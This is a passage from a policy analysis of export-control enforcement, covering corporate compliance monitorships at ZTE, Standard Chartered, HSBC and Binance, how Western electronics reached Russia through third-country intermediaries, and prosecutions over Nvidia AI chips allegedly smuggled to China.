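The company pays for the monitor, no matter who chooses it. The Criminal Division caps the monitor's hourly rate and approves a cost estimate before each phase of the work. The monitor typically writes a work plan, reads files, interviews staff, tests systems and sends the authorities a report with recommendations. The settlement sets out what the monitor may see.

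A monitor cannot fine anyone or stop a shipment. If the company resists, the monitor can only report this to the authority, which may extend the monitorship, collect a suspended penalty or treat the resistance as a breach of the agreement. The company can also object to the monitor's recommendations. Galeotti requires the company, the monitor and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year, and tells prosecutors not to assume that a company that objects is careless about compliance.

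### ZTE, 2017 to 2022

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the closest precedent for chip diversion because it used front companies to get American hardware to Iran. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to export unlawfully, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents, and paid $892 million. BIS suspended a further $300 million in penalties and a seven-year denial order. The judge sentenced ZTE to three years of probation under a monitor, who also had to audit its exports for BIS.

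The monitor was dealing with a company that had deceived its own advisers. In early 2016, ZTE set up a team to destroy or clean up records of its Iranian business before its outside lawyers and forensic accountants could see them. Team members who talked faced a penalty of about $150,000, according to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

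ZTE's deception continued after the plea. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for details of their jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

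ZTE asked why it would risk $300 million and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid disciplining staff. BIS replied that ZTE had taken equally irrational risks throughout the investigation. It also reasoned that another $300 million was unlikely to make ZTE truthful if paying $892 million had not. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the denial order, a step it has only threatened against Seagate and Applied Materials.

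The ban lasted 89 days. BIS lifted it after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, according to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). ZTE also had to replace its board and senior leadership. For ten years it must accept a team of compliance coordinators "selected by and answerable to BIS", according to the Commerce Department announcement reproduced in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The new agreement also required nine audit reports. In October the judge extended both ZTE's probation and the original monitor's work by two years.

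Official accounts differ on who caught ZTE's lie. BIS points to its own request for records, while Judge Ed Kinkeade, who supervised the probation, credits the monitor's team in his 2022 ruling in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (Northern District of Texas). The threat of exclusion evidently did more than the monitor to change the company. Kinkeade noted that ZTE dismissed the executives only because the Commerce Department forced it to, and that those executives chose their own successors.

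Cooperation improved for a while, and the monitor audited ZTE's businesses around the world. Then, in March 2021, a grand jury in Georgia indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. Chinese researchers had allegedly entered the United States to work at Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, and had worked at the laboratory instead. ZTE did not tell the court. It also became less cooperative with the monitor, who reported three more problems:

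- some subsidiaries and affiliates had no compliance programme
- ZTE had not corrected improper exports of controlled items
- the computer systems meant to enforce the rules were flawed or untested

The second of these concerned the central issue in the original case, but nobody established whether it was true. The Justice Department told the judge in February 2022 that it was not in a position to prove any of the three, and that BIS's coordinator should look into them. The judge therefore held a hearing on the visa fraud alone. Under the lower standard of proof used for probation, he found that allegation true and held ZTE responsible.

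The judge let ZTE's probation end anyway. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years of probation, normally the longest term, and it was unclear whether the law allowed any further punishment. He wrote that a company in this position had "little to no incentive to comply". He also thought ZTE would not have made much progress without the monitor. It had started with virtually no compliance programme and now had one in the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, although he called the programmes' effectiveness questionable and said ZTE had complied "sometimes".

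BIS's coordinator stayed on, with six years left in the term. In December 2025, The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department was investigating ZTE over alleged foreign bribery and that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether the company had broken the 2018 agreement. Those allegations are unproved.

### Standard Chartered, 2012 to 2019

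The British bank Standard Chartered stripped Iranian names from payment messages between 2001 and 2007, hiding about $250 billion of transactions. In September 2012 it agreed to pay New York's Department of Financial Services $340 million and to accept a monitor for two years. That December it signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department.

The New York monitor tested whether the bank could spot suspicious payments. The bank's software applied a set of detection rules, which were documented in a rulebook. When the monitor tried to test the documented rules on past data, it found that the rulebook did not match most of the rules the software used. The software had missed many potentially high-risk transactions, a good number of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, and the bank had not tested it well enough to notice.

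The regulator acted on this quickly. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank to Suspend Dollar Clearing for High-Risk Clients* (2014) sets out a $300 million penalty, two more years of monitoring and limits on the bank's dollar business. The bank had to stop processing dollar payments for high-risk retail business clients in Hong Kong and needed permission to open certain new dollar accounts. These limits would last until the detection rules met a standard the monitor approved. ZTE's monitor had no comparable leverage, and the company kept trading while the monitor's complaints went unresolved.

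The regulator's own investigators found that the bank had processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million, between November 2008 and July 2014. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019), some customers faxed their instructions to the Dubai branch from Iranian numbers, with the country code +98 printed at the top of the page. Staff suggested screening for the code in 2010, but the bank did not block such faxes until May 2014, when the change took less than a week.

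Online banking had the same weakness. In March 2012 the bank discovered that dozens of clients had reached their dollar accounts from Iran. Its technical staff said they could block Iranian internet addresses "if the business agrees". The bank did not fully shut off this access until July 2014, nearly two years after it accepted a monitor. One manager in Dubai advised an Iranian front company to change its name and open another account.

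The monitor may have missed these payments because the instructions came in through Dubai, while the 2014 order describes the monitor as examining the New York branch's controls against money laundering. The published orders do not show whether it also looked at Dubai.

In April 2019 Standard Chartered agreed to pay more than $1 billion to US and British authorities. The American share included $180 million for the New York regulator and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions*, a $240 million forfeiture and a $480 million fine. Prosecutors extended their agreement with the bank by two years, having already amended it five times. Two monitorships had just ended, and the authorities imposed no new monitor. An independent consultant chosen by the New York regulator took over for up to a year, with an option for a second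 year.

Most of the conduct behind this billion-dollar penalty took place before the bank was under supervision. The conspiracy the bank admitted ran from 2007 to 2011, according to the copy of the release in Iran Watch's *Standard Charter Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions* (2019). Standard Chartered said that the vast majority of the violations predated 2012 and none came after 2014. Still, several dozen illegal payments passed through New York in 2014, while the monitor was in place.

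The regulator credited Standard Chartered with significant improvements from about 2014, including new senior compliance staff. The monitor's findings, a $300 million penalty and limits on the bank's dollar business all came that year, while a new investigation was under way, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the monitor alone. Global Financial Integrity's *New Standard Chartered Settlement Underscores Insufficiency of Fines & Monitoring* (2014), a statement by a Washington group that campaigns against illicit finance, cites the 2014 penalty as proof that monitoring does not deter banks. It was published too early to account for the bank's later conduct.

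### HSBC, 2012 to 2017

HSBC, another British bank, agreed in December 2012 to pay about $1.9 billion. It admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and that it had broken US sanctions. Prosecutors deferred the charges for five years and required a monitor, a role filled by former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky.

In April 2015 prosecutors filed a summary of Cherkasky's latest report with the court, which said that HSBC was improving too slowly and that managers in part of its American investment bank had resisted critical internal audits. Early in 2016 HSBC told investors that the monitor had significant concerns about the pace of the bank's work and had found instances of potential financial crime.

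Prosecutors neither extended the agreement nor declared a breach. When the five years ran out in December 2017, they asked the court to dismiss the charges. The monitor was dissatisfied in 2015 and the Justice Department was satisfied enough two years later, but the public knows very little about what changed in between.

HSBC's later record is also hard to interpret. In January 2018 it agreed to pay about $100 million over fraudulent currency trading, but the trades dated from 2010 and 2011, before the monitor arrived. Journalists working from leaked bank filings reported in 2020 that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after the monitor's appointment.

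### Binance, 2023 to 2026

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking sanctions and anti-money-laundering law, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The Justice Department required a monitor for three years, and the Treasury required a separate one for five.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025, long before those terms were up, that Binance was close to a deal with the Justice Department to end its monitorship. A year later the exchange still had a court-ordered monitor, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026).

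By then the question was whether Binance had kept its side of the agreement. In June 2026 a group of Democratic senators asked the Treasury and the Justice Department about their oversight of the exchange, citing reports that it had helped Iran evade sanctions (Law360, *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*). In September the Justice Department accused companies of using Binance to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*).

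Prosecutors in Manhattan have also asked a court to let them seize $61 million that they say sellers earned from black-market Iranian oil and laundered through Binance. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of 9 October, reports that the Justice Department is reviewing whether Binance has complied with the 2023 settlement and investigating whether it broke sanctions by failing to stop certain transactions. Neither Binance nor its staff face charges over this, and the investigation could end without any. Binance says it keeps strengthening its controls and will cooperate.

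No public evidence shows whether either monitor noticed the transfers, warned the government or urged Binance to block them. The monitors may have prompted the prosecutors' investigation, or both may have missed the kind of customer they were there to catch.

### When finding a violation counts as success

Critics of monitors point to companies that broke the law again under supervision, while defenders reply that a monitor who uncovers a violation is doing their job. Knowing who found each violation helps in judging between these views.

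| Company | Problem | When it happened | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZTE | False claims about disciplining staff | 2016–2018 | BIS, by its own account; the monitor, by the judge's |
| ZTE | Visa fraud | 2014–2019 | Federal investigators |
| Standard Chartered | Faulty software for spotting risky payments | By 2013–2014 | The monitor |
| Standard Chartered | Payments for Iranian customers | 2008–2014 | The New York regulator's investigators |
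| HSBC | Slow reforms and resistance to audits | By 2015 | The monitor |
| Binance | Alleged transfers to Iran | Not established | Not public |

The monitors' clearest successes were in systems and management, while investigators found the unlawful transactions at Standard Chartered and the visa fraud at ZTE. This makes sense because monitors mostly examine whether a company's controls work, whereas investigators follow particular customers and can compel evidence from other companies. The defenders' reply is therefore strong for Standard Chartered's software, where the monitor found a fault the bank had missed and the regulator made the bank fix it, but much weaker for the Iranian payments.

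The reply does show why a simple count of repeat offenders is misleading. Suppose 100 companies settle without a monitor, 20 of them reoffend, and officials catch five. Another 100 comparable companies get monitors, who halve the number that reoffend to ten, but officials catch eight because the monitors make violations easier to see. The monitored group has 60% more known repeat offenders even though it has half as many actual ones.

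A monitor's findings also need to have consequences. Standard Chartered lost business within about a year of the monitor's tests, whereas prosecutors left ZTE's alleged improper exports to another agency. A company that sees no action on its monitor's complaints will reasonably conclude that the chance of punishment has barely risen.

### Few cases and sealed reports

There is almost no good evidence on whether monitors reduce reoffending. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its deferred and non-prosecution agreements worked. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. Reoffending is therefore common, but her figure does not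 separate companies that had monitors from those that did not.

Comparing reoffending rates between companies with and without monitors would be biased against monitors, because prosecutors impose them on the companies they trust least. The sample is also too small, since only a handful of companies have had monitors for breaking sanctions or export controls. If 20% of companies reoffended without a monitor and 10% with one, a researcher would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The closest useful evidence comes from studies of other kinds of corporate offending, in which Simpson, Rorie and colleagues found a small improvement when regulators combined inspections with penalties.

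Researchers could learn more from a few cases if they could read the monitors' reports. The report by HSBC's monitor stayed secret. A customer asked for a copy, and in 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of a redacted version. The government and HSBC appealed, arguing that publication would make staff less candid and show criminals where the bank was weak. In July 2017 an appeals court ruled that the report was not a court record the public had a right to see.

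ZTE's case is almost as closed, because the court sealed nearly all of its filings and hearings. In June 2022 Dow Jones and Reuters asked for access, partly because of reports that the monitor had a personal relationship with the court, according to *United States v. ZTE Corporation*, a page by the Reporters Committee, the press-freedom group whose lawyers represented them. The public cannot check the monitor's independence or the monitor's account of ZTE's exports.

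The arguments for secrecy have some force, since a report on a server maker might list the customers its staff suspect and the checks a smuggler could get around. But authorities could leave out those details and still publish a short account of what the monitor tested, how many recommendations the company carried out and why the monitorship ended. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor who studies monitors, argued in 2023 for public reporting of how monitorships turn out.

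### Fewer monitors, more audits

The Justice Department began to narrow its use of monitors in May 2025, when it was still unsettled whether they work. Galeotti's memo, which replaced the guidance in Polite (2023), *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, requires prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefit against its cost and its interference with the business. They must consider how serious a repeat offence would be, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how good its compliance programme already is and whether the company can test that programme itself. The monitor's total cost must be proportionate to the crime and to the company's profits and size.

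The department also began to review whether existing monitorships were still needed, according to Mondaq. Company leaders must now certify, under penalty of law, that they have built an effective compliance programme, which the memo calls a powerful incentive to comply without a monitor. ZTE's experience gives reason to doubt this, because a senior lawyer there had to certify in 2018 that the company's earlier assurances were wrong.

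The memo allows monitors in cases like chip diversion. It lists sanctions evasion among the offences serious enough to justify one, and a record of crimes committed under a regulator's supervision counts in favour of one. It also formally applies only to the Criminal Division, while the National Security Division handles most export prosecutions. But that division has recently taken a similar approach. Prosecutors decided that Cadence did not need a monitor, and the department's 2026 policy normally spares companies a monitor if they disclose their crimes.

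BIS has moved in the same direction. Its recent settlements with Coastal and Applied Materials rely on each company to check itself, and Applied Materials audits its Chinese sales internally. An internal audit costs much less than a monitor and may be enough for a firm that misunderstood a rule. It offers little protection against managers who hide transactions, because the auditors depend on records and staff those managers control. ZTE deceived an outside law firm and forensic accountants, and internal auditors would be easier to mislead.

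A monitor at a server maker could reduce that risk by choosing which orders to examine, comparing delivery addresses with later repair requests, and interviewing sales staff without their managers. But the monitor would normally have access only to the company's own records and premises. A reseller in Malaysia that never signed the settlement would have no duty to show the monitor its records. Even a visit to the reseller's warehouse might not reveal diversion, since prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case misled inspectors.

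## What happens when goods move through shell companies in third countries?

Resellers in third countries sell Russia most of the Western electronics it needs for its weapons. These resellers have signed no settlements and often own very little. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and other governments restricted exports to Russia of more than 2,000 categories of goods, from microchips to ski suits. Customs records from many countries, including Russia's own until 2023, let researchers follow what traders did next in a level of detail that few other cases of diversion allow.

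### How Western parts kept arriving

In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) at the Kyiv School of Economics traced Russia's imports of 45 categories of "battlefield goods", which Ukraine's allies consider the most important for Russian weapons. They found that these imports fell from $1.04 billion a month before the invasion to about $565 million a month from March to July 2022, then recovered to $932 million a month in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-invasion level.

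By then almost all of the trade ran through countries without export controls on Russia.

| Stage of the supply chain | Share of battlefield goods in countries with controls, January–October 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Headquarters of the company responsible for the product | 43.9% |
| Factory | 20.9% |
| Company that made the final sale to Russia | 9.7% |
| Place from which the goods left for Russia | 4.8% |

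If a factory in Malaysia made an American company's chip and a Hong Kong trader sold and shipped it, the chip would count only in the first row. Sellers in mainland China accounted for 38% of the trade, those in Hong Kong for 31% and those in Turkey for 7%. Ukrainian experts had also identified nearly 2,800 foreign parts in captured or destroyed Russian weapons. Producers in countries with controls accounted for 95% of these parts, although Russia may have bought some of them before the war.

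More recent figures are more favorable to the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly report from the same school, find that Russia's imports of high-priority goods have been less than half their earlier value for an extended period, even though its arms factories need more of them. China's share has risen from between 25% and 30% before the war to around 75%.

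The two results come from different data. The 2024 study used Russian records of individual transactions, which have since become incomplete. The newer one adds up the exports to Russia that other countries report. The United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, publishes no such figures. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), who wrote the tracker's first edition, acknowledge that this method undercounts evasion. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than reported.

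### The detour through Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between the four countries with few checks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, European exports to the region jumped by more than local demand could plausibly explain, according to Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) separates rerouting from ordinary growth by combining three comparisons. It compares trade before and after the sanctions, exports to countries such as Armenia with exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Suppose EU exports of sanctioned machinery to Armenia double while exports of unsanctioned goods to Armenia rise by half. If exports of the two kinds of goods grew at the same rate everywhere else,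 rerouting can explain the gap in Armenia, but an economic boom there cannot.

Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 20% to 45% more than exports of other goods. About half of the extra trade never arrived. European customs recorded the goods leaving, usually overland through Russia, but the destination country recorded no matching import. For certain engine parts, for example, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports worth 95% of Europe's recorded exports to them before the war, and 17% in 2022.

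This trick requires only paperwork that names a shell company in Kyrgyzstan, not an actual company with a warehouse there. The obvious remedy is to restrict transit, as the EU did in February 2023 for dual-use goods passing through Russia. The missing trade in those goods then shrank relative to unsanctioned goods, but it did not end.

Rerouting through the three countries made up for less than 10% of the direct trade that sanctions had stopped, but the share varied widely by product. For more than 450 product lines, the rise in exports to the three countries was more than half as large as the fall in exports to Russia, and for laptops it was larger than the fall.

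*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records that name each product's brand, so it can trace a Western-branded product made in China and sold from Hong Kong. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the loss, and a switch to brands from neutral countries replaced another 23% to 40%. Russia therefore replaced roughly 43% to 60% of the lost direct trade in these goods by value, and less by quantity because prices had risen.

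### What the detour costs

Western-branded goods became about 25% more expensive for Russian importers than comparable goods from other brands. Most of the mark-up seems to arise late in the journey. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price per unit of EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 3%, while that of those countries' exports to Russia rose by around 70%. Part of the 70% rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive products.

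By 2025 Russia was paying about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority Chinese goods, a premium of around 300%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Russia paid a premium before the war too, perhaps because it bought better versions. Across all its suppliers, the premium was below 50% for most of the war. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) also finds that sanctioned goods became more expensive even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions.

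Higher prices can make a recovery in trade look bigger than it is. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so each unit cost about twice as much.

Evasion may explain little of the overall rise in Russian import prices. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), a policy brief from a French economics institute, attributes the rise mainly to exporters taking larger margins on sales to Russia.

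High prices limit how much Russia can buy, but they also reward its suppliers. If scarcity raises a seller's margin from 50% to 100%, the chance of being caught must rise from 20% to 33% to deter the seller, even with a fine of twice the shipment's value. Effective controls therefore need stronger enforcement as they push prices up.

### Why listing intermediaries disappoints

The US usually responds to a foreign intermediary by adding it to a sanctions list or the Entity List. On 30 October 2024 the Treasury sanctioned 275 people and companies in 17 jurisdictions for supplying Russia (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers*, 2024). CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that new US listings have slowed to "an inconsistent trickle".

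Even a long list of sellers covers little of the trade, because it is spread across so many of them. The 15 largest sellers of battlefield goods to Russia in 2023 accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $8.8 billion that Bilousova and colleagues traced, or 14%. The largest, Agu Information Technology of Hong Kong, accounted for less than 2%. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), by the investigations group StateWatch, identified 55 Hong Kong companies that together shipped at least $55 million of sanctioned goods to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025, an average of about $1 million each.

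The buyer can also spread its orders across several companies. According to the U.S. Treasury, one Russian buyer, Promtekh, obtained high-priority goods through companies in Turkey, France and Hong Kong. If one of these companies is listed, the others can take over its orders.

Traders also replace blocked supply routes quickly. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new routes through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan took two to four months to appear. In the brand records, the share of Western-branded goods sold by neutral traders began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off near 40% in mid-2023. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western-branded goods came through new combinations of product, brand and exporting country. These figures measure how fast traders adapted to a new ban, not how fast they replaced a particular listed company. Replacing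 a company may take less time, since the buyer already has suppliers and freight agents and needs only a new company name on the invoices.

Suppose a shell company handles 2% of the trade, more than any seller did in 2023, and its owners need three months to replace it. Listing the company removes at most 0.5% of a year's trade. Officials would need 20 such listings a year to reduce the trade by 10%, and fewer if the owners prepared no replacements in advance. A listing can still disrupt the trade if it strands goods or money in transit. Listings have less effect in Hong Kong because its government enforces only UN sanctions, so a listed company there can stay in business.

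In Russia's oil trade, one organisation can use many names. *FT Uncovers Network of Shell Firms Exporting $90Bln in Sanctioned Russian Oil* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found 442 web domains using a single private email server, and matched some of them to companies that had shipped more than $90 billion of Russian crude. In shipping, *Opaque structures* (Global Trade Review) reports that S&P Global counted 777 newly formed companies with links to Russia whose vessels had called at Russian ports. Officials who sanction one company at a time will fall behind such networks, but the shared server suggests that they could find and sanction many of the companies together.

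Established firms in neutral countries respond to US pressure in different ways. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied shipping records from several neutral countries and found that firms headquartered in sanctioning countries cut their exports of sanctioned products to Russia, while local firms increased theirs. Local firms that exported more to sanctioning countries complied more. These firms could lose customers in those countries, a risk that shell companies don't face.

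### The threat to foreign banks

Banks in neutral countries have even more to lose, because most international banks need dollars. Even before Washington threatened these banks, there was less rerouting through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan of products that traders usually finance with letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment. Banks in the buyer's and seller's countries check the parties before they issue or confirm these letters.

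In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the Treasury use secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party, usually by cutting off their access to the US market or the dollar. According to ThePrint, a bank could be cut off from the US financial system even if it did not know it was involved.

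Banks reacted within weeks. Turkish banks halted transactions with Russia for a month, and Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier, according to *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*, a blog post that cites Reuters. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* mentions reports that banks in China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia also delayed or refused Russian payments.

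India is the clearest case for controlled goods. In 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of Indian electronic components, navigation equipment and similar items. In July 2024, the US Deputy Treasury Secretary reportedly wrote to India's banking association with a veiled threat to banks that financed such trade. Russia's monthly purchases had reached $137 million by August, second only to its purchases from China, and fell to $7 million in September.

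Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because August's record came after the letter. However, banks may need some weeks to change their checks, and goods already paid for would still ship. Some trade may also have moved to Thailand, whose sales of high-priority goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, but that is only about a quarter of the drop in India's sales.

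In China the effect faded. The larger Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024, and trade between the two countries fell sharply. From May, Russian companies made arrangements with smaller Chinese banks, and trade began to recover in the second half of the year (GIS, *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*). Trade shrank again in 2025 but grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026 and was heading for a record, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). These totals include cars, phones and oil, so they do not show whether trade in controlled goods also recovered.

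A small bank with no American business can ignore the threat of secondary sanctions, especially if the goods aren't paid for in dollars. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions*, found that the share of Russian imports invoiced in yuan rose by 33 percentage points in 2022 and 2023, and that fear of secondary sanctions was one reason. The most effective US threat therefore encouraged a shift to yuan that makes the threat weaker.

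Washington has also been reluctant to cut off a major Chinese bank. Doing so would leave many American companies unable to pay their Chinese suppliers, as Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* explains. Chinese banks know this, so they find the threat much less believable than a bank in Ankara or Mumbai would.

Prices give another reason for caution. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China after the order. If the bank threat had made this trade much costlier, sellers might have raised their prices. But customs prices would not include commissions that Russian importers paid separately to payment agents, or reflect orders that failed because no bank would handle the money.

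### Which measures raised the cost, and which moved the trade?

| Measure | Who had something to lose | Effect on trade | How traders adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export bans, 2022 | Western manufacturers and exporters | Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70% | Neutral traders and other brands replaced part of the loss at higher prices |
| EU limits on transit through Russia, 2023 | EU exporters and carriers | Fewer dual-use goods went missing, relative to other goods | Some still went missing |
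| Listing of intermediaries | The listed company, often a shell | A large share of trade was never covered | New companies and routes |
| Threat to foreign banks, December 2023 | Banks that need dollars | Sharp falls in trade with Turkey and India | Smaller banks, yuan payments and payment agents |

The export bans and the threat against banks raised the cost of supplying Russia because they affected companies with lasting businesses, which gave up some sales to protect the rest of their trade. Listing shell companies mostly shifted the trade elsewhere. Because the measures reinforced each other, no estimate isolates the lasting effect of any one of them.

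Pressure has continued to reduce some kinds of trade. Russia's trade minister said "parallel imports", Western-brand goods imported without the trademark owner's consent, fell 45% to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Weaker demand and a switch to Chinese brands may explain some of the fall. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that imports of industrial equipment roughly halved in 2024, while new supply routes opened through Gabon, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

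### How AI chips differ

Russia's suppliers draw on a vast market of ordinary parts. Bilousova and colleagues list more than 250 companies whose products have repeatedly turned up in Russian weapons, and many of these companies sell cheap components by the million through distributors. By contrast, a few American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips that US export controls cover, and a limited number of server makers build them into machines. BIS can therefore reach most of the supply by pressuring a small group of solvent companies, which is impossible for a part that hundreds of distributors stock.

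The high value of each server helps both investigators and smugglers. A server with eight advanced AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the $1 million in goods that an average Hong Kong company in the StateWatch sample shipped over a year is equivalent to about three servers. Investigators have far fewer shipments to check, and each one involves a large payment. But registering a new company and flying the goods by an indirect route add almost nothing to the price of a server, and a shell company that lasts for only one order can still move a valuable cargo.

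A large AI cluster is harder to hide than a microchip for a drone, which can sit in a drawer until someone solders it onto a board. The cluster needs a building, a heavy power supply, cooling and fast networking, and its owner will want spare parts and software updates. Sellers and officials can look for the building, and a repair request can reveal where a server ended up. But a buyer in China can avoid making such requests by hiring local engineers and doing without the warranty.

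When Western firms stopped selling to Russia, China could supply many of the same goods, and in some categories it replaced almost all of the lost supply. China has no larger friendly producer to turn to for AI chips, though it can use less capable chips from its own chipmakers or rent computing power abroad. A ban on sales to China therefore leaves a larger shortfall than a ban on sales to Russia, but each diverted chip is also worth more to the buyer, which raises the smuggler's margin.

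Trade statistics are also less useful for detecting chip diversion. The surge in exports to Kyrgyzstan stood out because the country had no plausible use for the goods. Malaysia and Singapore have large, growing data-centre industries, so an extra thousand servers would not stand out. Risinger and colleagues had the same problem with Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, whose lawful imports are too large for researchers to pick out the goods that go on to Russia.

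A threat to banks would also be harder to carry out. The December 2023 order concerns Russia's military industry and does not cover chips sold to China. Indian banks could comply fairly easily because the money came from Russia, which marked the payments as risky. If a Malaysian company buys servers from an American maker, its bank sees one data-centre business paying another. The payment that would reveal the scheme, from the Chinese buyer to the Malaysian company, may pass through a Chinese bank in yuan or be labelled an investment or a loan. A bank in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore that needs dollars would have good reason to question such payments if officials told it what to look for.

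## How have AI chips reached China, and how many?

US prosecutors have brought at least six criminal cases since August 2025 over Nvidia hardware sent to China without a licence. The schemes they describe resemble the trade with Russia. A buyer lies to the seller about who will use the hardware, and a company in Southeast Asia sends it on. A Texas reseller and a broker in the largest case have pleaded guilty, but much of the rest has not been proved.

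| Case | Hardware | Alleged route | Latest public step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, 2022–2025 | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200 chips stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, 2024–2025 | Overseas under false labels | Guilty pleas by the owner and the company, October 2025 |
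| Thailand case | Servers from a Californian maker, from 2023 | Thailand | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to one buyer, 2024–2025 | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, October 2026; charges against a fourth person, December 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers, 2023–2024 | Malaysia and Singapore | Charges against the owner, September 2026 |

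The A100 is the oldest of the Nvidia chips in these cases, followed by the H100, the H200 and the B200.

### Resellers and shell companies

Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, despite its name, never completed a property deal and bought chips for customers in China (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). It reportedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers (Dennis, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, 2026) from two companies registered in Hong Kong (SFist, 2025). Agents stopped the H200 chips before they left the country. The Department of Justice (2025) accuses the four defendants of falsifying paperwork and inventing contracts.

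The Hao Global case is better established. The company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports between October 2024 and May 2025. The Department of Justice values the chips he exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. According to Dennis, Hsu bought them from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them under labels such as "adapter modules". Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with a fake brand. The US attorney in Houston said the company had "virtually no assets or resources".

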